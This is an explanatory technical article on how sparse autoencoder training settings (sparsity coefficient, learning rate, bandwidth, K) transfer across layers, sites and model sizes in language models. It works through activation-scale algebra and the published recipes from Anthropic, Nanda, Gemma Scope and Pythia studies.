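# How well sparse autoencoder training settings carry over between layers, sites and model sizes

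## Sparse autoencoders, their training settings and what it means for a setting to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. The language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and revises that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Single entries of the vector rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction. On this account, the directions overlap, but the overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this explanation.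 Researchers use an SAE to try to recover those directions. The SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers then examine the directions one at a time to find ones that respond to, for example, apostrophes or legal terms.

Training an SAE requires choosing a few settings in advance, including the weight on sparsity and the learning rate. A large model also has many places to train one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers all of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers and three sites in each, for a total of 126 places. Searching for good settings separately at each place would multiply the compute needed, which is already large. Tuning at one place and reusing the settings elsewhere takes less compute, but whether it works depends partly on how success is defined.

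### One vector through an SAE

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $n$ entries. The SAE has $M$ hidden units, or latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$; $M$ is its width. The encoder and the decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder's output $f(x)$ holds one number per latent, zero or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts that $f(x)$ gives. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. In early SAEs it was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Training lowers a loss that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in a general form (leaving out optional extra terms):

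$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on latent activity, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight.

As an invented example, let $n$ be 2, and let three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −1, and the decoder has no bias. The activation vector (3, 0.5) gives dot products of 3, 0.5 and 2.2. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero gives latent activations of 2, 0 and 1.2. The decoder outputs 2 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.72, 0.96), which has a squared error of 0.29. If $S$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, then $S$ is 3.2, and at $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is 0.29 + 0.32 = 0.61. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over millions or billions of vectors.

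Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents, which is 2 here. But that number changes in jumps and provides no gradient, so early work used the L1 penalty instead. The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent that should output 1, at $\lambda$ = 1. Minimising $(1-f)^2 + f$ gives $f$ = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs half of the vector even though a perfect reconstruction was available. The L1 penalty also requires every decoder column to be held at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the decoder columns to match.

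Two later designs avoid the L1 penalty. The TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought this design to language models at large scale. In the example, with K = 1 and no encoder bias, it keeps the 3 and returns (3, 0). The squared error is 0.25, slightly less than before, with one active latent instead of two. The JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. A threshold of 2.5 would produce the same output here. Its loss directly penalises the number of active latents. Because this count provides no useful gradient for learning the thresholds, training estimates the effect of moving a threshold from the values within a small window around it. The width of that window is the bandwidth $\varepsilon$.

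### The three sites

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Each layer therefore has three sites where activations can be read: the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output.

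The exact reading point varies between projects. Lieberum and colleagues took the attention output before the block's last linear map, with the outputs of all heads joined into one vector. They took the MLP output after the normalisation step that follows it in Gemma 2, and the residual stream after the MLP had added its output. They also point out that an error matters more in the residual stream, because everything that later layers receive passes through it. A single block contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large relative error in one block's output is a small error in the whole.

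### The settings

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ | Too many latents are active on each token | Few latents are active and the reconstruction is poor |
| K (TopK only) | The reconstruction is poor | Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens |
| Learning rate | Training needs many more tokens to converge | Training becomes unstable or diverges |
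| Width $M$ | The reconstruction is worse at the same sparsity | Compute rises and more latents may die |
| Batch size | Parallel hardware stands partly idle | The same tokens yield fewer weight updates |
| Number of tokens | Training stops before the SAE has converged | Further compute buys almost nothing |
| Warm-up length | The full learning rate or penalty hits untrained latents | Little of the run takes place at the final values |
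| Bandwidth $\varepsilon$ (JumpReLU only) | Thresholds fail to train and the SAE is not sparse | Sparsity is good but the reconstruction suffers |

The entries for $\varepsilon$ follow the sweeps of Lieberum and colleagues, who chose 0.001. The entry for a high K follows Gao and colleagues, whose SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, began to learn such dense latents at around K = 256 and clearly learned them at 512. Warm-up means starting a value low and raising it over the first part of the run. In *Gemma Scope*, the learning rate rose from a tenth of its final value over 1,000 steps, and $\lambda$ rose from zero over 10,000.

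Published training settings differ a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, while the Gemma Scope team used 0.00007 on 4 to 16 billion. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, comes with a learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 1,024, a width of 4,096 and 200 million samples. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens.

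Part of the spread arises because the settings depend on each other. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the SAE's width, so making an SAE four times as wide halves that limit. The number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small. The best learning rate for training to convergence was also about a quarter of the best one for getting the lowest error from a fixed compute budget. A learning rate copied from a paper may therefore not suit an SAE with a different width or training budget, even at the same layer.

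### Measuring a trained SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The simplest measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean.

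FVU ignores what the language model does with the vector. Two other measures take that into account: researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the true activation and record how much worse it predicts text. With CE for the model's average prediction loss (cross-entropy),

$$\text{delta loss} = \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}},$$

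where $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation by zeros.

Loss recovered and delta loss can rank the same SAEs in opposite orders. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list two SAEs trained at layer 20 of Gemma-7B with the same $\lambda$ and learning rate. The one on the residual stream recovers 97% of the loss and the one on the MLP output 83%. Yet the delta loss is 0.486 for the residual stream, about nineteen times the 0.025 for the MLP output. The rankings differ because loss recovered measures delta loss relative to how much zeroing the site's output raises the model's loss. Zeroing the residual stream there raises the loss from 2.54 to 19.59, while zeroing the MLP output raises it only to 2.69. This makes loss recovered a bad measure for comparing sites. Gao and colleagues object to it on the same grounds, since even a poor SAE on the residual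 stream can score high.

A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, activates. The cut-off is a convention. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in ten million tokens, and the JumpReLU paper does so if it activates on fewer than one token in ten million. Dead latents waste compute and make reconstruction worse than the autoencoder's nominal width would suggest. When Gao and colleagues trained without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. One common remedy is resampling, which re-initialises dead latents at intervals. Another is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the live latents' remaining error.

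Sparsity and fidelity pull against each other, so neither number means much alone. The usual practice is to hold everything else fixed, train one SAE for each of several values of $\lambda$ (or K), and plot every SAE as a point, L0 on one axis and fidelity on the other. On the attention output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, the Gated SAE paper's runs of ordinary ReLU SAEs include these points:

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Loss recovered |
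|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 69% |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 83% |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 93% |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 97% |

Changing $\lambda$ moves an SAE along the sparsity-fidelity curve. Cunningham and colleagues found this curve smooth, with no knee that would make one value of $\lambda$ the natural choice, and took that as some evidence against a single correct way to split up the activations. So no $\lambda$ is best in itself, and people training SAEs choose an L0 and look for the $\lambda$ that gives it. The learning rate, the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ are different because better values can improve the whole curve. A fair comparison of two learning rates therefore needs SAEs with about the same L0.

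### What "transfer" can mean

Asking whether a setting transfers can mean asking whether training still works at the new place, whether the same value still gives the same L0, or whether it is still the best value available. These questions can have different answers. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone tunes $\lambda$ and the learning rate on the residual stream of layer 5 for an L0 of 40, then reuses both at three other places.

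| Place | L0 | Dead latents | FVU | Best FVU at L0 = 40 after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, residual stream (tuned here) | 40 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 12, residual stream | 160 | 2% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Layer 5, MLP output | 41 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Layer 20, residual stream | 40 | 3% | 0.30 | 0.23 |

At layer 12 training works, but L0 is four times too high. The FVU of 0.12 looks like an improvement only because four times as many latents are active on each input, and a larger $\lambda$ would bring L0 back to 40. At the MLP output L0 is almost exactly right, but most of the latents are dead, which a trainer who checked only L0 would miss. The run at layer 20 looks normal in every respect, and the trainer would need the new search to learn that different settings would have cut the FVU from 0.30 to 0.23.

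One run per place is enough to check stability, dead latents and L0. Checking whether a value is still the best takes several runs at the new place, which reusing the value was supposed to avoid.

The mismatch between L0 and dead latents also occurs in practice. In the Gated SAE paper, ReLU SAEs at seven combinations of layer and site in Gemma-7B share $\lambda$ = 0.00005 and a learning rate of 0.00075. The trainers had already divided the reconstruction error by the average size of the activations to help settings transfer. L0 stays in a fairly narrow range, from 17 to 37, but the share of latents still alive varies from 26% to 99%.

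Claims of transfer are often vague about whether the settings were close to the best or only gave stable training. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that with rescaled inputs their default settings "transfer quite reliably" to other models, sites and layers. This clearly includes stable training, but it is harder to tell whether the defaults were also close to the best for each model, site and layer.

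Some designs remove the question of whether L0 transfers by letting the user specify it. In a TopK SAE, K fixes L0 wherever the SAE is trained. In the BatchTopK variant, which *SynthSAEBench* includes, K fixes the average L0 over a batch. The JumpReLU paper describes a version that uses the penalty $\lambda\,(\text{L0}/\text{target} - 1)^2$ to push L0 toward a target, and SAEs trained this way on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B after layer 20 ended close to their targets. None of these designs settles the problem of dead latents or the choice of learning rate. Most people who reuse settings don't search for the learning rate again, but Gao and colleagues swept it across layers and sites of GPT-2 small and found that the best value varied by less than a factor of two.

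## Why the same number acts differently at another layer

The same sparsity coefficient can act differently at another layer because activations are larger in some parts of a model than in others. The activation scale $c$ of a site is the root mean squared norm (length) of its activation vectors. Changes in $c$ cause much of the trouble with reusing settings, and we can use simple algebra to work out which settings they affect and by how much.

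### How much the scale varies

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or 4.9-fold in total. The attention and MLP outputs also grew, although the attention outputs shrank from around layer 30. The explanation they favour, which they call a guess, is that old information is hard to erase, but because every block normalises the stream before reading it, the model can outweigh that information by writing new information at a larger size. In some of the EleutherAI models they measured, the norm fell instead.

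Activation norms also differ between sites within one layer. For the residual stream to grow by 4.5% in a layer, the norms of the attention and MLP outputs must add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's norm. At that minimum, the stream's norm would be 22 times their sum, but the outputs in GPT2-XL were above the minimum, so the gap was smaller. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues report that raw norms "can vary over multiple orders of magnitude" between layers and sites, so the factor of 20 in the examples below is not extreme.

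### The sparsity coefficient

Write $x = c\,u$, where $u$ has a mean squared norm of 1. Take any SAE that reconstructs $u$ as $\hat{u}$ with latent activations $g$, and multiply its biases and thresholds by $c$. The result is an SAE for $x$ with the same latents active, with latent activations $f = c\,g$ and with the reconstruction $\hat{x} = c\,\hat{u}$. The decoder columns still have length 1. With an L1 penalty, its loss is

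$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1 = c^2\left(\|u-\hat{u}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\|g\|_1\right).$$

The number of active latents doesn't change with scale, so with an L0 penalty

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0 = c^2\left(\|u-\hat{u}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\,\|g\|_0\right).$$

The factor $c^2$ in front doesn't change which SAE has the lowest loss, so training on $x$ with coefficient $\lambda$ has the same optimum as training on $u$ with $\lambda/c$ under L1, or $\lambda/c^2$ under L0. If someone tunes $\lambda$ at one site and reuses it at a site whose scale is 20 times larger, the penalty is effectively 20 times weaker under L1 and 400 times weaker under L0. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, the penalty with the same $\lambda$ would become 4.9 times weaker under L1 and about 24 times weaker under L0.

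The difference between the two penalties comes from how each treats a single latent. Suppose the activation vector is $a$ times the latent's direction. Under L1, minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1$, an amount of 1 shrinks by half, as in the earlier example, but an amount of 20 shrinks by only 2.5%. Under L0, activating the latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes an error of $a^2$, so it lowers the loss whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For a given $\lambda$, both cut-offs are fixed, so when every activation becomes 20 times larger, components that were more than a twentieth of the cut-off now exceed it.

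How much L0 then rises depends on how many weak components there are, which the algebra doesn't determine. In the Gemma-7B attention runs from the previous section, for example, cutting $\lambda$ by a factor of nine raised L0 about thirtyfold.

### Thresholds and the bandwidth

A JumpReLU SAE has two more quantities in the units of the activations, the thresholds and the bandwidth $\varepsilon$. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient for the threshold $\theta_i$ of latent $i$ from a batch of $N$ vectors as

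$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\Big(2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x_\alpha-\hat{x}_\alpha)-\lambda\Big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder column and $\pi_i$ is its pre-activation, the encoder's value before the threshold applies. In the paper's experiments, $K$ is 1 inside the window around the threshold and 0 outside. If we multiply all activations and thresholds by $c$, the first term in the large bracket grows by a factor of $c^2$, because it contains a threshold times an error. $\lambda$ has to grow by the same factor to keep the balance between them. The fraction inside $K$ stays the same only if $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor of $c$.

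Suppose, for illustration, that one vector in a thousand falls inside the window at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 when the scale is 1. A batch of 4,096 then contains about four vectors that carry information about this threshold. At a scale of 20 with the same $\varepsilon$, the window covers a twentieth as much of the distribution, so only about one batch in five contains such a vector. Gradient estimates based on so few vectors are noisy, and Lieberum and colleagues attribute the failure of training at a low $\varepsilon$ to this kind of noise.

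At a scale of 1/20, the window is instead too wide, equivalent to 0.02 at a scale of 1. A lone latent at $\lambda$ = 0.0006, one of the values in *Gemma Scope*, has its best threshold at $\sqrt{0.0006}$, or about 0.024. A window nearly as wide as the threshold includes many vectors far from it, which biases the estimate.

### The learning rate

It is less obvious that the learning rate should depend on scale, because most SAE training uses Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. A loss that is $c^2$ times larger therefore still moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step.

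However, how far some parameters have to move does depend on $c$. Biases and thresholds are proportional to $c$, while the encoder and decoder weights are not. At the *Gemma Scope* learning rate of 0.00007, a bias that starts at zero needs about 14,000 steps to reach 1, even if every step goes in the right direction. To reach 200, it needs about 2.9 million steps. With batches of 4,096, that is almost 12 billion tokens, while most *Gemma Scope* SAEs trained on 4 or 8 billion.

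Raising the learning rate 200-fold would solve the problem for the biases but make the steps too large for the weights. In a model with 2,304 entries per activation vector, such as Gemma 2 2B, an encoder row of length 1 has entries of around 0.02. A step of 0.00007 changes such an entry by about 0.3%, while a step 200 times as large, 0.014, changes it by about two thirds. No single learning rate therefore suits both the weights and the biases at a site with very large activations. Very small activations also cause problems. At a scale of 0.01, a threshold of 0.024 becomes 0.00024, and a single step of 0.00007 changes it by more than a quarter.

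### Three remedies

The most thorough remedy is to divide all activations at a site by one constant, so every SAE trains on vectors of the same average size. Lieberum and colleagues divide by $c$, which gives a mean squared norm of 1. Anthropic's interpretability team, in its online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, instead scales to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in the vector. *Llama Scope* (2024) does the same for its suite of Llama-3.1-8B SAEs, which all share one learning rate.

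With rescaling, $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$ and the distances that biases have to move no longer depend on $c$. After training, Lieberum and colleagues multiply the thresholds and biases by $c$ and leave the encoder weights unchanged, so the SAE accepts raw activations without a rescaling step.

Another approach leaves the activations alone and divides the squared error by their mean norm, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for some of the ReLU SAEs in the Gated SAE paper. If the mean norm is close to $c$, the loss under L1 becomes

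$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{c} + \lambda\|f\|_1 = c\left(\|u-\hat{u}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|g\|_1\right),$$

and $c$ no longer affects the balance between the two terms. Under L0 the same division gives

$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{c} + \lambda\|f\|_0 = c\left(\|u-\hat{u}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\|g\|_0\right),$$

so at a site 20 times larger the penalty is still 20 times too weak. An L0 penalty needs division by the mean *squared* norm, which under L1 would overcorrect and make the penalty 20 times too strong. Neither division helps with the learning rate or $\varepsilon$, since the SAE still receives the raw activations.

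The remaining option is to fix sparsity directly. A TopK SAE has no $\lambda$. Multiplying all pre-activations by the same positive number doesn't change which K are largest, so L0 is K at any scale. A BatchTopK SAE can lose this invariance after training. The SAELens library saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, according to Decode Research's guide to the library, *Training SAEs*. The saved SAEs have a fixed threshold, so larger activations would push more latents over it.

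The L0 of a JumpReLU SAE trained with a target L0 still depends partly on the activation scale $c$, because the penalty, $\lambda\,(\text{L0}/\text{target}-1)^2$, is added to a squared error that grows with $c^2$. On rescaled activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with an ordinary L0 penalty at $\lambda$ = 0.0006 had an L0 of about 50. At the optimum of that loss, one more active latent lowers the error by about $\lambda$, so the error near L0 = 50 falls by roughly 0.0006 per latent. With a target of 50 and the $\lambda$ of 1 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, the target penalty would balance this at an L0 only 1.5% above the target. If the activations were 20 times larger, the error would fall 400 times as much per latent, and L0 would end well above the target.

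| Remedy | $\lambda$ with L1 | $\lambda$ with L0 | $\varepsilon$ | Learning rate for biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the inputs | No longer depends on $c$ | No longer depends on $c$ | No longer depends on $c$ | No longer depends on $c$ |
| Divide the error by the mean norm | No longer depends on $c$ | Weaker by $c$ | Must grow with $c$ | Still depends on $c$ |
| Fix K | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Still depends on $c$ |
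| Set a target L0 (JumpReLU) | Not used | Weaker by $c^2$, but matters less | Must grow with $c$ | Still depends on $c$ |

### Converting a coefficient between conventions

The same algebra makes published coefficients comparable. Rescaling activations from a norm of $\sqrt{n}$ to a norm of 1 means dividing an L1 coefficient by $\sqrt{n}$ and an L0 coefficient by $n$. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, lists an L1 coefficient of 5 on normalised activations. In a model with $n$ = 2,304, where $\sqrt{n}$ is 48, an L1 coefficient of 5 at norm $\sqrt{n}$ is equivalent to 5/48, or about 0.104, at norm 1. An L0 coefficient of 5 would become about 0.002.

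The effect of a coefficient also depends on how the error is defined. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues average the squared error over the $n$ entries instead of summing it, and for these ReLU SAEs they also divide by the mean norm. Undoing both steps gives an equivalent coefficient of about $n\lambda$ at norm 1. For their $\lambda$ of 0.00005 on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, which has 3,072 entries, this is about 0.15. At the same width, a coefficient of 5 at norm $\sqrt{n}$ is equivalent to about 0.09 at norm 1. The original coefficients, 0.00005 and 5, differ by a factor of 100,000, but their equivalents at norm 1 differ by less than a factor of two.

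The two norms are interchangeable within one model if $n$ is the same at each site, but not between models of different widths. An L1 coefficient of 5 at norm $\sqrt{n}$ equals 0.18 at norm 1 in GPT-2 small, where $n$ is 768, and 0.125 in GPT2-XL, where $n$ is 1,600. Anthropic chose $\sqrt{n}$ so that a given $\lambda$ would mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes, but whether it does depends on how many concepts are active at once.

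Suppose each vector is a sum of $k$ perpendicular directions in equal amounts. Each amount is $1/\sqrt{k}$ if the vector has norm 1, and $\sqrt{n/k}$ if it has norm $\sqrt{n}$. A latent's cut-off then stays in proportion to these amounts across models if $k$ is constant under norm 1, or if $k$ grows in proportion to $n$ under norm $\sqrt{n}$. Real activations needn't follow either pattern, so a coefficient that carries over well between layers may still need retuning in a wider model.

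### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Scale doesn't fully explain the differences in L0, which remain large even when the scale is cancelled out. In the Gemma-7B runs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the error is divided by the mean norm, which removes $c$ from the L1 balance almost exactly. Yet at $\lambda$ = 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.00075, L0 ranges from 57 on the residual stream at layer 6 to 610 on the MLP output at layer 13. Dead latents may account for part of the gap, since only 12% of latents were alive in the first SAE and 44% in the second. The learning rate may also contribute, because dividing the error by the mean norm doesn't rescale the biases.

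The same number can also act differently because rescaling by a constant can match the total size of the activations at two sites, but not how that size is distributed over directions. Suppose that, after rescaling to a mean squared norm of 1, the mean activation is zero and a single direction holds 90% of the variance (an invented figure). One or two latents are enough to reconstruct that direction. The other latents can only reduce the error on the remaining 10%, which has a scale of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. By the formulas above, the effective penalty on this part is $\lambda/0.32$ under L1, about 3.2 times $\lambda$, and $\lambda/0.1$ under L0, or 10 times $\lambda$.

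At $\lambda$ = 0.0006 with an L0 penalty, the cut-off for a lone latent is again about 0.024. That is 2.4% of the typical size of the whole vector at a site with evenly spread variance, but 7.7% of the typical size of the rest of the vector at the site with the dominant direction. Many components that would activate a latent at the first site are therefore lost at the second, and L0 is lower. The loss is hard to see in FVU, because an SAE that reconstructs only the dominant direction already has an FVU of 0.10. This is most likely to matter at attention outputs, whose variance tends to be concentrated in fewer directions.

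Lowering $\lambda$ by a factor of 10 would restore the balance for the weaker directions, but finding that factor takes a new search. Scaling every direction to equal variance would avoid the search. It would also change the reconstruction objective, because errors in directions with almost no variance would then count as much as errors in the dominant one. A fixed K needs no sparsity penalty, although a K chosen at one layer may not suit another.

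A large constant offset has a similar effect. If the mean vector accounts for 90% of the mean squared norm, the decoder bias can learn that vector without activating any latent, but the penalty on the part that varies is still 3.2 or 10 times stronger than at a site with no offset. Subtracting the mean before measuring the scale is an easy fix in this case.

A few unusual tokens can also distort $c$. Heimersheim and Turner found that the residual stream at the start-of-text token, unlike at other tokens, has a norm that grows enormously in the first layers. Suppose one vector in 1,024 is 100 times as long as the others. The root mean squared norm is then 3.3 times the typical norm, while the mean norm is only 1.1 times. After division by $c$, ordinary vectors would have a norm of about 0.3, and the effective L0 penalty on them would be almost 11 times stronger than intended. Lieberum and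 colleagues avoid this by leaving out start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens.

Even after rescaling, one bandwidth doesn't suit every latent. Latents that represent weak directions have smaller pre-activations, so the same bandwidth $\varepsilon$ covers a larger share of their range. Rajamanoharan, who is first author on the JumpReLU paper, has acknowledged in an online comment that a bandwidth can sometimes be too wide, and that adapting it during training would first require a reliable method.

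## From one-layer models to GPT-2 small and Pythia

In October 2023, Anthropic published one of the first detailed recipes for training SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023). The researchers used a one-layer model, partly because small SAEs take little compute to train, which let them try many settings quickly. Over the next few months, other researchers applied parts of the recipe to models with more layers and more than one site to choose from.

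### Anthropic's one-layer recipe

The transformer had a residual stream of 128 entries and one MLP block with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues read the activations right after the MLP's ReLU, so each vector had 512 entries. The earlier sections discuss MLP outputs, which the block computes by passing these 512 numbers through one more linear map. The SAEs had widths from 512 to 131,072, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096 latents, called A/1.

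Bricken and colleagues trained with Adam for a million steps in batches of 8,192 vectors, or about 8 billion vectors in total. To keep the batches varied, they drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and shuffled them. They initialized the decoder bias to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

They also resampled dead latents. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million vectors). Each received a new direction, copied from an input that the SAE tended to reconstruct badly. Its new encoder weights were a fifth of the usual length, so that it would activate weakly at first and not disturb the others. The procedure adds several more settings to the recipe, and they matter, because resampling too often made training diverge.

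Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector, as the Gated SAE paper later did, but summed the L1 penalty over the latents. The effect of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ therefore depends on the size of the vector. If $\lambda$ were copied from their 512-entry site to one with 2,048 entries and the same activation scale, it would be four times as strong.

They found that lower learning rates gave a lower loss and more interpretable latents, but only with enough training steps. They found no single measure of success, so they relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, L0, how often latents activated, and reading examples by hand. They supported their modifications with intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations, because they had added the modifications at different times and these can interact. In *Dictionary Learning Optimization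 Techniques*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues attached a similar caveat to a later Anthropic recipe, which they offered to outside groups as a starting point.

Bricken and colleagues also report that the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, the optimiser and how repetitive the data is all seemed to affect the number of dead latents. Halving the batch size while keeping $\lambda$ and the learning rate the same could therefore produce more dead latents, even with the same model and site.

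Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with matching settings on two transformers that differed only in their random seed. The two sets of SAEs found similar latents. For example, the activations of a latent for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its counterpart. But two models with the same architecture and training data probably have similar activation scales, so this is only weak evidence that the settings would carry over to other layers or larger models. Bricken and colleagues made no claim about those, and wrote that there was "enormous uncertainty" about scaling, including how the best width and amount of data would change with model size.

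### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment in the same month on gelu-1l, an open one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons and a smoother activation function than the ReLU (Nanda, 2023, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*). He trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, eight per neuron as in A/1, on 2 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which took about 12 hours on one GPU.

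The first few attempts failed because the L1 coefficient was too high and almost all the latents died. With a coefficient of 0.003, the SAE recovered 92% of the loss, and a good share of its latents were interpretable. However, about 60% of the latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in A/1, where another 4% were dead. Removing Nanda's rare latents lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. None was completely dead, so a count of dead latents would not have shown that more than half of the SAE was nearly useless.

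Nanda suspected the resampling, which re-initialised the weights instead of following Anthropic's more elaborate procedure. The code reset every latent that activated on fewer than one token in 100,000, but this stopped working after about 1.6 billion tokens, when the rare latents began to drift above that cut-off. Nanda also trained on a quarter as many tokens as Anthropic, and a bug let the lengths of the decoder columns drift away from 1, which weakens the L1 penalty's effect on sparsity. Because so much differed, the replication is better evidence for the method than for any particular setting.

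In a comment under the post, Nanda described training SAEs on the two-layer model gelu-2l "with the same parameters". Some latents were truly dead and few were merely rare, except at one layer, probably the last, where the dead latents disappeared again. The same settings therefore gave different patterns of dead latents at different layers of one model. The pattern also differed from gelu-1l, but Nanda had switched from MLP activations to MLP outputs, so that difference could come from the site or from the model.

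Moving the SAE from the MLP activations to the MLP outputs made sense. In gelu-1l, the MLP's last linear map turns 2,048 numbers into 512, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space can't affect the rest of the model. An SAE trained on the activations still uses capacity to reconstruct them. An SAE trained on the outputs avoids this and, with the same number of latents per input dimension, needs only a quarter as many latents.

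Others soon used Nanda's code on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The online collection *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* covers the residual stream and the MLP output at every layer, 24 sites in all, with 1 billion training tokens for each SAE. Its description gives no settings or results for individual layers, so it doesn't show how well the settings suited each site. For attention outputs, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that moving from a two-layer model to every layer of GPT-2 small did not take much iteration.

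### Pythia: the residual stream and the MLP

Cunningham and colleagues released a first version of their paper shortly before Anthropic's appeared, and later published it at ICLR 2024. They worked on models with several layers, mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M from the research group EleutherAI. They trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and swept the sparsity coefficient, which they call α. The sweeps gave the smooth curve described earlier, without a "bump" or "knee", but a sweep at one site, such as the MLP of layer 0, can't show whether the same α would give the same sparsity elsewhere.

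They compared residual-stream layers in Pythia-70M using α = 0.00086 throughout, with twice as many latents as entries in the vector. They scored each latent by having GPT-4 describe what activates it and GPT-3.5 predict its activations from that description. In early layers, the latents scored far better than those of simpler methods, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, their scores were roughly level with those of independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the final layer there was almost no improvement.

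Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the scoring may miss what late latents do, since such latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output. The fixed coefficient is another possible cause. The effective penalty may have differed between layers, in which case the comparison mixes the effects of depth and sparsity. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 at every layer would separate the two.

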